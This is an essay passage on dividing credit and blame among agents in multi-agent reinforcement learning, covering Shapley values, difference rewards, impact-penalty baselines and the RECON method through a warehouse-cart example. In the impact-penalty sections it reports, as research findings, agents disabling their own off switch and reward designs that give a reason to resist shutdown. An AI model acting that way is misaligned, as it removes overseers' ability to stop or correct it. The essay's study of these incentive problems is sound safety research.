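For the carts, r is 12. With 1,063 orders, we can estimate one cart's share to within half a minute with 95% probability, however many other carts there are. For all twenty estimates to be that accurate at once with the same probability, 1,926 orders are enough. Each order requires 19 new coalition values, so 1,926 orders take about 37,000 simulations, or 25 days instead of two years.

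Small samples, however, can give poor estimates. With three carts and only two sampled orders, there is a 4 in 9 chance that cart 1 comes second in neither, which makes its estimated share 0 instead of 4.

### Shapley values in multi-agent learning

*Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all earlier work on Shapley values in multi-agent learning used the explicit formula. Shapley Q-value (Jianhong Wang and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate how much an agent's action adds to a group's future reward, then averages this over a sample of groups. Shapley counterfactual credits (Jiahui Li and colleagues, 2021) also rely on sampling, and extend COMA's kind of comparison from single agents to combinations of agents. *SHAQ* (2021) applied Shapley values to Q-learning, in which agents learn how good each action is and then pick the best. It describes the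 Shapley shares as a fair way to assign credit that leaves each agent's optimal policy unchanged.

Newer methods often depart from the formula, and the departures matter if we want to use the numbers as shares of harm.

In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that Shapley Q-value makes training slow and unstable. Their method, HIS, divides half of the team's reward equally and the other half by Shapley value. They report that it did best on all 21 simulated tasks, which included pairs of robot hands throwing and catching objects. The baselines included several methods with a shared reward, but the paper compares the methods using learning curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state.

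HIS samples only two groups per estimate in the robot-hand tasks, which may be enough for training but would be nearly useless for assessing a single incident. HIS also breaks the null player axiom because it splits half of the reward equally. If the team included a third cart nowhere near the corridor, HIS would assign it 2 of the 12 minutes. Ding and colleagues prove that no subgroup could do better by leaving the team, but the proof assumes that a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. That assumption fails in the corridor, where a newcomer adds 12 minutes to a group of one and 0 to a group of two.

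In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid coalition values. They train each agent's estimate of its own value so that the estimates add up to the team's value, which is the efficiency axiom, and they build the other axioms into the networks and the learning rule. They tested this on a predator-prey game and StarCraft battles in which the developer controlled only some of the team. For both base algorithms, the best version had either all the axioms or all except efficiency. When the partners were of an unfamiliar type, the version without efficiency did as well as the full version or better in most cases.

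They also prove that the resulting values are Shapley values. I find this hard to accept as a statement about attribution. The uniqueness theorem is about a rule that satisfies the axioms in every possible game. In a single game, shares can add up to the right total and still be wrong. If three carts are always in the corridor together, the harm is 12 whether or not cart 1 is extra wide, so an agent trained only on the full group could never learn whether the right shares are 4, 4 and 4 or 8, 2 and 2.

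### A language-model team with measurable groups

The coalition values are easy to obtain for some tasks. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) had teams of small language models search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other. Each team submitted every pair that any member claimed to have found, so the researchers could get v(S) by scoring the claims made by the members of S, without running the team again.

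In the paper's worked example, a team looks for four contradictions. Each correct claim adds 0.25 to the team's score, each false claim subtracts 0.0625, and duplicates count once. Member 1 makes two correct claims, member 2 repeats one of them and adds a false claim, and member 3 makes three false claims, so the team scores 0.25. The last column below shows the results of removing one member at a time from the same run.

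| Member | Score of its own claims | Shapley value | Team score lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 3 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Members 1 and 2 split the credit for the claim they share. Removing one member at a time would give neither any credit for it, because the other still has the claim. Member 3's share is negative, since the team would have done better without that member.

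He and colleagues then trained teams of four for 40 steps with different credit rules. They measured precision, the percentage of claims that were correct, and F1, which combines precision with the percentage of contradictions found. F1 was 10.5 before training, 10.9 after training on the shared team reward, and 15.9 after training on Shapley credit. Precision was 33.3 before training, 15.3 with the shared reward, and 58.4 with Shapley credit. In teams of eight, training improved F1 much less, from 19.5 to 20.1.

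The credit in this experiment combined Shapley shares with some of the team score, and half of any positive share went to members whose messages the finding had cited. In a variant where each member could open only its own portion of the documents, the Shapley shares alone did about as well as the full credit. The citations still address a gap in the Shapley shares, because when we leave out member 1's claims, we keep everything that member 2 found with the help of member 1's messages.

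### SHARP

SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy, trains a planner that divides a question into parts and hands them to worker agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), the paper that introduced it, gives the full Shapley formula and then explains that computing it would be intractable. It defines a worker's credit as

credit(m) = R(run) − R(run with worker m masked)

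where R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a difference reward whose default action is to blank out the worker's contribution. The planner gets an amount proportional to the workers' average credit, counting negative credits as zero. The algorithm removes one worker at a time from the full group and never evaluates a smaller group.

The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value. The two agree if there is only one worker, or if each worker's effect doesn't depend on the others, but they can differ greatly when workers interact. Suppose two workers independently find a fact without which the answer would be wrong. Masking either worker changes nothing, so SHARP gives each 0, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the answer needs both workers, SHARP gives each 1, while the Shapley value still gives each 1/2. These two cases parallel the three-cart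 and two-cart corridors, respectively.

Two surveys describe SHARP as closer to a Shapley value method than its published algorithm is. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) says that it applies sampled attribution based on coalitions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* says that it uses Shapley sampling, and criticises it because the cost grows combinatorially with the number of agents. The published algorithm needs only one masked run per worker, so its cost doesn't grow combinatorially.

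SHARP averaged 32.56 across four benchmarks of question answering and web research, compared with 30.81 for the strongest baseline, MATPO, which gives every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, SHARP scored 50.76 and MATPO scored 47.00. Giving credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the gain came from crediting both. These results are evidence that difference rewards help language-model teams, but not evidence about the Shapley value.

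The paper also uses these credits to evaluate the team. After training, 12.96% of the workers had positive credit, 4.40% had negative credit, and the remaining 83% or so had zero. The paper suggests that much of the zero-credit work is redundant or neutral and that future systems could prune it more aggressively. But removing one worker at a time can't distinguish a worker that did nothing from one that duplicated essential work, so a developer who pruned every worker with zero credit might remove both copies.

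### Groups that never acted

A team of ten that always works together has experience of only one group out of 1,024.

Sometimes it is possible to run the smaller groups. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which language models of different sizes bid for tasks and judge one another's plans. The paper measures a group's value by letting only that group take part. The system seldom picked the smallest model to do coding tasks, but that model still had a relatively high Shapley value on them because its judgements and contributions to a shared memory helped the others.

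That works because the auction can run with any set of bidders, but agents that have trained together may depend on one another. Suppose cart 2 has learned to follow cart 1 through the corridor, and that without cart 1 it would wait in the entrance and delay people by 6 minutes. The harm from cart 2 alone is then 6 minutes, and the Shapley shares of the original 12 minutes become 3 for cart 1 and 9 for cart 2. If we instead retrain cart 2 to work alone, it does no harm by itself, and the shares go back to 6 each. Both are reasonable ways to decide what cart 2 would have done alone, and the choice between them moves a quarter of the harm from one cart to the other, even though the actual incident is the same.

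*SHAQ* avoids this difficulty by assuming that an agent's policy stays the same whichever group it joins. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, assumes this too, and also that agents outside a group don't affect the group's value. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but cart 2 shows why a fixed policy may not give a sensible coalition value. HIS trains its critic on the full team's actions and then masks the actions of absent members, so the critic has to extrapolate for every smaller group. Shapley values can also depend heavily on what absent members are assumed to do. In the experiments of *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), changing this from standing still to copying a random player's action shifted the values by an average of 73.1 reward units.

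*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for language-model teams that replays the original conversation up to the first turn of a missing agent. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing ones produce a fixed baseline output. The method has not yet been tested in experiments. It uses Shapley values only when the team succeeds. A failed run scores 0, leaving nothing to divide, so the method looks for the first error instead. Computing Shapley shares of a failure would first require a measure of how much harm it did.

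Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to rerunning smaller groups at all. The same agents can produce different results if they speak in a different order, so v(S) may not be a single number. They instead use a language model to trace which statements in the original run supported the final answer, and compute Shapley shares from those links. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, where the ordinary Shapley value was well defined, their method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the full Shapley calculation. The two methods ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

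This method measures which agents' statements went into the answer, and these can be quite different from the agents whose mistakes would do damage. Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little to an answer's content, but disturbing their output caused a large drop in the score.

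## What should an agent's behaviour be compared with?

Shapley shares depend on what the absent agents would have done, difference rewards depend on a default action, and impact penalties depend on a baseline. The choice of comparison matters much more in an impact penalty than in a difference reward.

Suppose an agent has three options, which are worth 10, 7 or 4 to the other people in a building. An engineer could score each option by subtracting a baseline from its value, or by penalising its distance from the baseline in either direction.

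| Option | Value to others | Value minus 10 | Value minus 7 | Penalty for distance from 10 | Penalty for distance from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −6 | −3 | −6 | −3 |

Subtracting a baseline ranks the options in the order A, B, C, whatever the baseline is. Penalising distance from 10 also favours A, but penalising distance from 7 favours B and makes A exactly as bad as C. An agent penalised for distance from 7 would therefore avoid helping people as strongly as it avoided harming them by the same amount.

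An engineer can also penalise only losses. With a baseline of 7, A and B then both score 0 and C scores −3. The agent no longer has a reason to avoid helping. But if B finishes its task slightly faster than A, the agent will choose B and leave people 3 worse off than they could have been. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind. It subtracts the estimated value of doing nothing from that of an action, Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅), and penalises the agent only if the result is negative. A difference reward whose default is to do nothing uses the same subtraction. Here the default can affect which action the agent prefers only because the penalty ignores positive results.

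For a single move, the choice of baseline in a difference reward mainly affects noise. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* treats the ordinary shared reward as the special case where the baseline is 0, and gives a condition under which a counterfactual baseline reduces noise. In an impact penalty, the baseline is a standard of conduct, because it determines which changes count against the agent.

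LEICA, from *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), measures the size of the changes an agent makes but uses it only for teaching. It applies COMA's kind of subtraction to predicted changes in the environment instead of to value, comparing the change an agent directly makes with the average size of change under that agent's own policy. It then weights the result by how much the change influences what follows and how much that matters to the team's value. Without these weights, the method couldn't distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one of the same size.

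### Baselines and default actions

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one.

A difference reward computed at each step, with doing nothing as the default, makes the stepwise comparison, since it keeps everything that has happened so far and replaces only the latest action. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) similarly describes difference rewards and COMA as estimating how the team would do if we averaged out one agent's decisions and held all the earlier context fixed. Removing an agent's actions from the whole history, as the Wonderful Life Utility can, corresponds to the inaction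 baseline. No default action corresponds to the starting state, because one agent's actions can't keep the rest of the world from changing.

Doing nothing is also different from being absent. A cart that stops in the middle of the corridor is doing nothing but still blocks the way. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an early definition of the inaction baseline was based on a world where nobody had ever deployed the agent. Later work used a baseline where the agent is present but idle, and its presence alone can affect the environment.

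### Over several moves

The proof that a default action cannot mislead an agent applies only to a single move. Over several moves, the problem Parkes identified returns, because the agent's earlier actions can change the state in which we apply the default.

Suppose a cart can either carry its shelf through the corridor or put it down there, and putting it down saves the team 1 minute. If the shelf is in the corridor on the next move, it delays people by 12 minutes, and by then the cart can't prevent the delay. The two options compare as follows when the first default is to carry the shelf through.

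| | Put the shelf down | Carry it through |
|---|---|---|
| Team's total reward | 1 − 12 = −11 | 0 |
| Difference reward, first move | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward, second move | −12 − (−12) = 0 | 0 |
| Sum of difference rewards | 1 | 0 |

Putting the shelf down is worse for the team by 11, but it raises the sum of the difference rewards by 1. On the second move, both situations being compared have a shelf in the corridor, so the harm cancels.

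This problem affects a proof by Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, adds up an agent's difference rewards from the current move onward and subtracts the same average as the Aristocrat Utility. They argue that this leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, but the proof treats the whole subtracted sum as independent of the agent's current action, even though the sum covers later states, which that action helps to determine. If the cart puts its shelf down with probability p, it gets 1 − p for doing so and −p for carrying the shelf through, and 0 on the second move in either case. Putting the shelf down still looks better by 1, so the cart learns to do it more often. The argument holds when an agent's actions don't influence later states.

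COMA avoids this because it compares estimates of total future reward from the current state. Putting the shelf down has a value of −11, which already includes the 12-minute delay, compared with 0 for carrying it through.

Dr.Reinforce nevertheless did better than COMA in the experiments on 10 × 10 grid worlds. In one game, agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other, they had to keep a moving prey in sight. COMA fell behind as the teams grew, and with five or eight agents chasing the prey, it did worse than agents that learned independently. These results don't fix the proof, and in the landmark game, immediate rewards are a fairly good guide to what an agent should do, because a step towards an uncovered landmark generally improves the team's reward at once. A game in which agents could take actions that cause harm only later would be a harder test.

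*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a baseline generally biases learning if it includes anything that the action affects. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, apply this condition in a method for language models that search for evidence. The method returns to a saved decision point and restores the search tools to their state at that point. It then runs both the action the model chose and an alternative, and the same frozen model finishes each attempt. The alternative may depend only on what happened before the decision. Meng and colleagues prove that a baseline that changes with the chosen action adds an extra term to the update, which they warn can reverse the direction of training.

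On MuSiQue, the method gave a correct answer with complete evidence 36.82% of the time, 3.86 percentage points more than a method with the same access to replays. That comparison tests how the two methods use their replays, so it isn't evidence about how to choose the alternative. But choosing the alternative before seeing what an agent did is sensible for attribution too, because otherwise we can make a bad decision look good by comparing it with something worse.

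### Sushi and a vase

To test the baselines for impact penalties, Krakovna and colleagues also needed a measure of how far the world had moved from each one. A simple candidate is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

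d = (1/n) · Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all n possible states x. R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it shrinks with distance, so at a discount of 0.99 a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. If a room has 100 states and the vase is intact in 50 of them, breaking it gives an undiscounted d of 0.5, provided that the agent could otherwise have reached all 100. Every state counts equally, even if nobody cares about it, although Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback.

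Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in small grid worlds. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to knock the sushi off the belt, because it would have been penalized for the change from the start if the person had eaten the dish. They call this interference. Neither inaction baseline caused it, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

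In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent usually took the vase off, collected the points and then put the vase back to be broken, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. The stepwise baseline penalises a change only when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

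| Baseline, with relative reachability | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interference | desired behaviour |
| Inaction | desired behaviour | offsetting in three of four versions |
| Stepwise inaction | desired behaviour | desired behaviour |

The exception in the vase world was the undiscounted version that penalises only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version does not count it as a loss, and the agent has nothing to offset.

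Krakovna and colleagues averaged each result over 20 runs. For each penalty in each world, they chose the weight β that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent, so the results show each penalty at its best. A designer who already had such a score could give it to the agent instead of using a penalty. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, since the starting-state penalty caused interference even with the best β.

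Another world gave the agent a chance to disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability penalised only losses, but not when it penalised changes in either direction. Penalising changes in both directions also discourages improvements, as did the penalty that made option A as bad as option C.

For attribution, the starting state is a poor baseline because it makes the agent responsible for changes other people cause, such as someone eating their lunch. The inaction baseline attributes effects better in the vase world than its score suggests. The vase is intact because of the agent, and comparison with the baseline correctly shows this. Offsetting arises because the agent is penalised for that effect.

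### Harm that arrives later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the agent is never penalised.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation in which the agent does nothing from some point onward. We run one simulation from the current state, with the vase in the air, and another from the baseline state, with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent can be penalised when it lets go. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two simulations at every step and give step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a vase that breaks after two steps contributes 0.9² = 81% of the full penalty. Comparing the simulations at one fixed step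 is simpler, but misses anything that happens later.

Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that rollouts can still give bad incentives. In her example, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light further along the road. If the car accelerates and then does nothing, it will hit the pedestrian, so the agent is penalised for this when it accelerates. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty.

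Suppose the pedestrian's death counts as a deviation of 50. The agent receives a penalty of 50 for accelerating, whether or not it later stops. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, stopping adds another 50, because the pedestrian survives when by default they would have died. An agent that stops therefore receives a total penalty of 100, while one that kills the pedestrian receives 50. Counting only losses removes the extra penalty for stopping, but still gives the agent no credit for it.

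Vika points out that undoing an earlier action can be desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close the door behind it, but an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt should not put it back. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either action. She proposes returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, for example at every step that the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no distinct finished state. The continuing reward could also outweigh harm that the agent does after finishing, and it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

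### Doing nothing in a moving car

A cleaning robot that stops moving is usually harmless, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that on a winding road the stepwise baseline is always a crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee that the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The three options from the start of the section also apply here. Let A be careful driving, B careless driving and C doing nothing, so that the baseline is now 4. Penalising distance from 4 favours doing nothing, which ends in a crash. Penalising only losses from 4 makes all three options equal, because neither kind of driving is worse than crashing. Plain subtraction gives 6, 3 and 0, and so still ranks careful driving first.

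In the comments under Vika's post, one reader suggests that the difficulty arises because the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what shouldn't. Vika replies that the baseline only describes what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. This is reasonable, but once the penalty depends on distance from the default, or on losses relative to it, the default also determines which behaviour goes unpunished.

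A designer could compare the agent's behaviour with a policy known to be safe, such as staying in lane at a steady speed, instead of with doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues consider this time-consuming and not always feasible. They also criticise rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its current action, because an agent that jumps, for instance, could not prepare to land. They suggest letting the agent continue with its current policy instead. This gives it credit for the landing, but makes the predicted harm depend on how well it behaves later.

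Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the case where nobody deployed the agent. Their baseline value is how well things would go in that case, including whatever people would achieve themselves. An agent is harmful if its performance falls below this baseline. They object to the more common comparison with the best possible performance, because it can't separate harm from help that could have been better. If people would have had 7 without the agent, option B does them no harm, although it falls 3 short of the best option.

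The paper then adds a second reference point, the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. The closer an agent brings people to that value, the more catastrophic its performance. In the paper's example grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the second value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has wiped out half of the difference between them. Because the measure compares values rather than distances, the agent is not penalised for making people better off.

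For the car, the world without the agent might have a human driver, or the car might be parked in a garage. The same AI driver could be harmful compared with a parked car, which hits nobody, but beneficial compared with human drivers, who sometimes hit people. The definition also concerns the agent's expected performance before deployment, so a city could use it to decide whether to allow AI drivers, but not to attribute a particular crash.

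### What the absent carts would have done

In the Shapley calculations so far, we have mostly assumed that absent carts stay out of the corridor. Here are the shares for two carts that both entered, under that assumption and two others.

| What absent carts do | Harm with neither cart's real action | Harm with one cart's real action | Harm with both | Each cart's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
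| Enter half the time | 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Whatever is best for the company | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The last row assumes that the company values each trip through the corridor as highly as 15 minutes of other people's time. Sending both carts is then worth 30 − 12 = 18 minutes and sending one is worth 15, so the optimal choice is to send both and block the corridor. Since the harm also occurs under optimal play, the calculation attributes none of it to the carts. Optimal play is therefore a risky baseline when the goal gives too little weight to the people harmed.

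Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume instead that agents outside the group do whatever makes the harm least likely. Their reason is that the agents would, in retrospect, have preferred to avoid the outcome. In the corridor with two carts, this gives the same result as assuming that those agents stay out. The two assumptions give different results if an agent could have helped prevent the harm.

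Suppose carts 1 and 2 block the corridor while cart 3 stands outside, where it could have opened a side door and let everybody past. If the default is to do nothing, adding cart 3 to a group never changes the harm, and the shares are 6, 6 and 0. If the default is instead to minimise the harm, leaving cart 3 out of a group means that it opens the door. The harm then occurs only when all three carts act as they did, so each gets 4. Whether cart 3 should get a third of the harm for not opening the door depends on whether opening it was its job, which the Shapley formula does not take into account.

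*Collective eXplainable AI* favours standing still as the substitute for an absent agent's actions. In its apple-harvesting game, agents that acted at random or copied another player's actions could destroy apple trees and lower everyone's reward. The Shapley values from random actions and from copying differed by an average of 20.5 reward units, much less than the gap between copying and standing still. The paper calls standing still the most faithful choice in that context. The context matters because a cart that stands still in the corridor causes the harm we are trying to measure.

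Research on software failures makes the same choice explicit. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) divide responsibility for a failed run among the states a program can be in. For each group of states, they ask whether the program could have avoided the failure by behaving differently there, with its behaviour at the other states on the run held fixed. For states the run never visited, an optimistic calculation assumes that the program's behaviour helps to avoid the failure, and a pessimistic one assumes that it helps to cause it.

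Under the optimistic assumption, only states on the actual run can have any responsibility, and *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) reports that all those responsible have equal shares. The paper concentrates on the pessimistic version, which can distinguish degrees of responsibility and in one example gives shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Whether responsibility comes in degrees can therefore depend on an assumption about states the program never reached.

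*Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) treats the best and worst cases as bounds on what a group could achieve, which at least shows the uncertainty. For cart 1 acting alone in the corridor, the harm is 0 if cart 2 stays out and 12 if it comes in.

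## Can a shared side-effect penalty be split into useful individual penalties?

A shared penalty is easy to split when the agents don't interact, because each can learn from the harm it does alone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that many safety costs instead depend on where several agents are at once, and describes assigning blame for them as an open problem. The warehouse corridor is one of these harder cases.

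### How RECON divides the penalty

RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors, is a method for exactly this situation. Rustagi and Saisubramanian presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task, ignoring the others. It can do this because the method assumes that a robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own actions.
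2. A central monitor computes the joint penalty for what all these policies do together. If the penalty is below a preset tolerance, nothing more happens.
3. Otherwise, a central program called the blame resolver divides the penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again on its own, with its share of the penalty as a second objective.

The task takes strict priority over reducing the penalty. When a robot replans, it considers only actions that keep its loss in task performance within a permitted limit, called the slack, and chooses among those to reduce its penalty. With a slack of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, an action may be at most 10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5 worse for the task than the best one available in that state. With no slack, the penalty only affects the choice between actions that are equally good for the task.

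RECON divides the penalty by comparing the real state with its counterfactual neighbours. These neighbours differ from it only in features that the robots can change and that determine the harm, such as the sizes and locations of the shelves they are moving. For cart 1, RECON changes only the features that cart 1 controls. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that ordinary counterfactuals, which vary every feature, lead to incorrect blame. For example, moving a robot to another spot gives no information about the harm from several robots carrying large shelves.

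Let R be the current joint penalty, Rᵢ the lowest penalty that agent i could have brought about by changing its own features, and R* the maximum penalty. Each agent gets a score, and its blame is its proportion of the total score multiplied by R:

bᵢ = ½ · [R* + ε + (R − Rᵢ)]

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / Σ bⱼ

Here ε is a small positive number, which I'll ignore. The comparison is therefore with the best the agent could have done, not with doing nothing.

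Suppose the maximum penalty is 10 and the current penalty is 6. Agent 1 could have cut it to 2, and agent 2 could not have cut it at all. Their scores are ½ · (10 + 4) = 7 and ½ · (10 + 0) = 5, so their shares are 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 and 6 × 5/12 = 2.5. Agent 2 is assigned over 40% of the penalty even though it could not have reduced it.

The R* in every agent's score causes this. It seems to be there to keep scores positive when all of an agent's alternatives would have made things worse. But it also means an agent that could have prevented all the harm gets at most twice as much blame as one that could have changed nothing. In the corridor, where the maximum penalty is 12, the shares compare with Shapley values as follows.

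| Situation | RECON shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two carts block the corridor | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Three carts block it | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Three carts block it, and cart 1 is wide enough to do so alone | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Carts 1 and 2 block it, and cart 3 is in another building | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 6, 6, 0 |

With three ordinary carts, RECON does better than the difference reward because it still assigns all 12 minutes. The last row is more worrying, and the problem it shows gets worse with more carts. If two carts out of 100 block the corridor and the other 98 could not have affected the harm, those two get about 0.24 minutes of blame each, while the other 98 share more than 11 of the 12 minutes.

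These shares might be good enough for teaching. The two carts in the corridor still get twice as much blame as any other cart, so a ranking by blame puts them first. The shares' small size also matters less than it would in an ordinary reward, because a robot never gives up more task performance than the permitted slack to reduce its share.

### What the experiments found

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated domains, averaging their results over five layouts of each. In one, underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral if several of them carried samples close to it. In another, robots cooked soup and had to keep the ingredients away from the rubbish bins. The third was the warehouse.

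The penalty in these simulations grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot in a corridor added very little. If we set the formula's constants to 1, eleven robots with large shelves incur a penalty of ln 12, or about 2.48, and removing one robot lowers it by only 0.09. The eleven difference penalties would add up to just 0.96, while RECON would divide the whole 2.48 equally, giving each robot 0.23. This kind of penalty therefore suits a method that divides the total. It is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that robots are harmless alone, because under the same formula the first robot incurs 0.69, more than any later one adds.

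RECON reduced the penalty more than difference rewards and considerate rewards (described below) did, in all three domains and with different team sizes. Only half of the robots changed their policies in these comparisons. In a separate test with 25 robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian varied this proportion from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots with the most blame, and found that RECON could reduce the harm without changing most of the team. This makes sense in the two-cart corridor, where people can get past if one cart stays out.

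The generalised version uses supervised learning to extend the penalties to states the robots have not visited.

| Domain | Considerate reward | Difference reward | RECON | Generalised RECON, trained with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater sampling | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Kitchen | 121.3 | 174.4 | 205.1 | 288 |
| Warehouse | 9.1 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 19.0 |

RECON's run time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. An exact Shapley calculation for 100 agents would need about 10³⁰ coalition values, so RECON's speed is an advantage.

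There was also a test with two physical robots, on a map where they could not avoid harm completely.

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| Task policies only | 40.33% ± 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% ± 6.73 |
| Considerate reward | 46.83% ± 4.77 |
| Generalised RECON, trained with counterfactuals | 10.33% ± 5.33 |

The paper reports these figures as the "percentage of NSE states encountered" (NSE stands for negative side effect) but gives no denominator, so they could be percentages of the robots' steps or of the harmful states on the map. Either way, RECON's advantage is large compared with the variation between runs, while the difference reward was barely distinguishable from having no penalty.

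I would be cautious about concluding from this that difference rewards work poorly in general. According to an earlier version of the paper, its difference-reward baseline always used the counterfactual with the highest penalty as the default, which is an unusual choice. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also report that the penalty in the robot test applied when either or both robots carried a box over a marked location, so the harm was not purely joint.

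### Does a smaller penalty mean less harm?

We can judge individual penalties by the same two criteria used for difference rewards. The first is whether the rewards are factored, meaning that an agent's action improves its own reward exactly when it improves the total. The second is how learnable they are, meaning how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own behaviour.

RECON's shares don't always satisfy factoredness. Suppose two carts meet in the corridor, and cart 1 can wait for cart 2 at a wide spot or a narrow one. At the wide spot, the carts delay people by 6 minutes if cart 2 has a large shelf and not at all if it has a small one. At the narrow spot, they delay people by 5 minutes with either shelf. Cart 2 has a large shelf today, and the maximum penalty is 6.

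| | Cart 1 waits at the wide spot | Cart 1 waits at the narrow spot |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 6 | 5 |
| Harm cart 1 could have prevented | 1 | 0 |
| Harm cart 2 could have prevented | 6 | 0 |
| Cart 1's score and share | 3.5, giving 2.21 | 3, giving 2.50 |
| Cart 2's score and share | 6, giving 3.79 | 3, giving 2.50 |

The narrow spot is better for people, but cart 1's penalty is higher there. At the wide spot, cart 2 could have prevented all the harm, so it is assigned most of the penalty. If cart 1 moves to the narrow spot, cart 2 can no longer help, so cart 1 is assigned a larger share of a slightly smaller harm. A difference penalty with staying out as the default would rank the spots correctly, at 6 for the wide spot and 5 for the narrow one. Dividing by everybody's scores reverses that order because cart 1's action changes cart 2's score as well as its own.

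RECON then attaches the blame to the robot's own local state, so that the robot can plan alone. This makes the penalty highly learnable, since the other robots no longer affect it. However, entering the corridor with a large shelf is harmful only when cart 2 is there, and a penalty based on cart 1's state alone can't reflect that. As a result, cart 1 may avoid the corridor even when it's empty.

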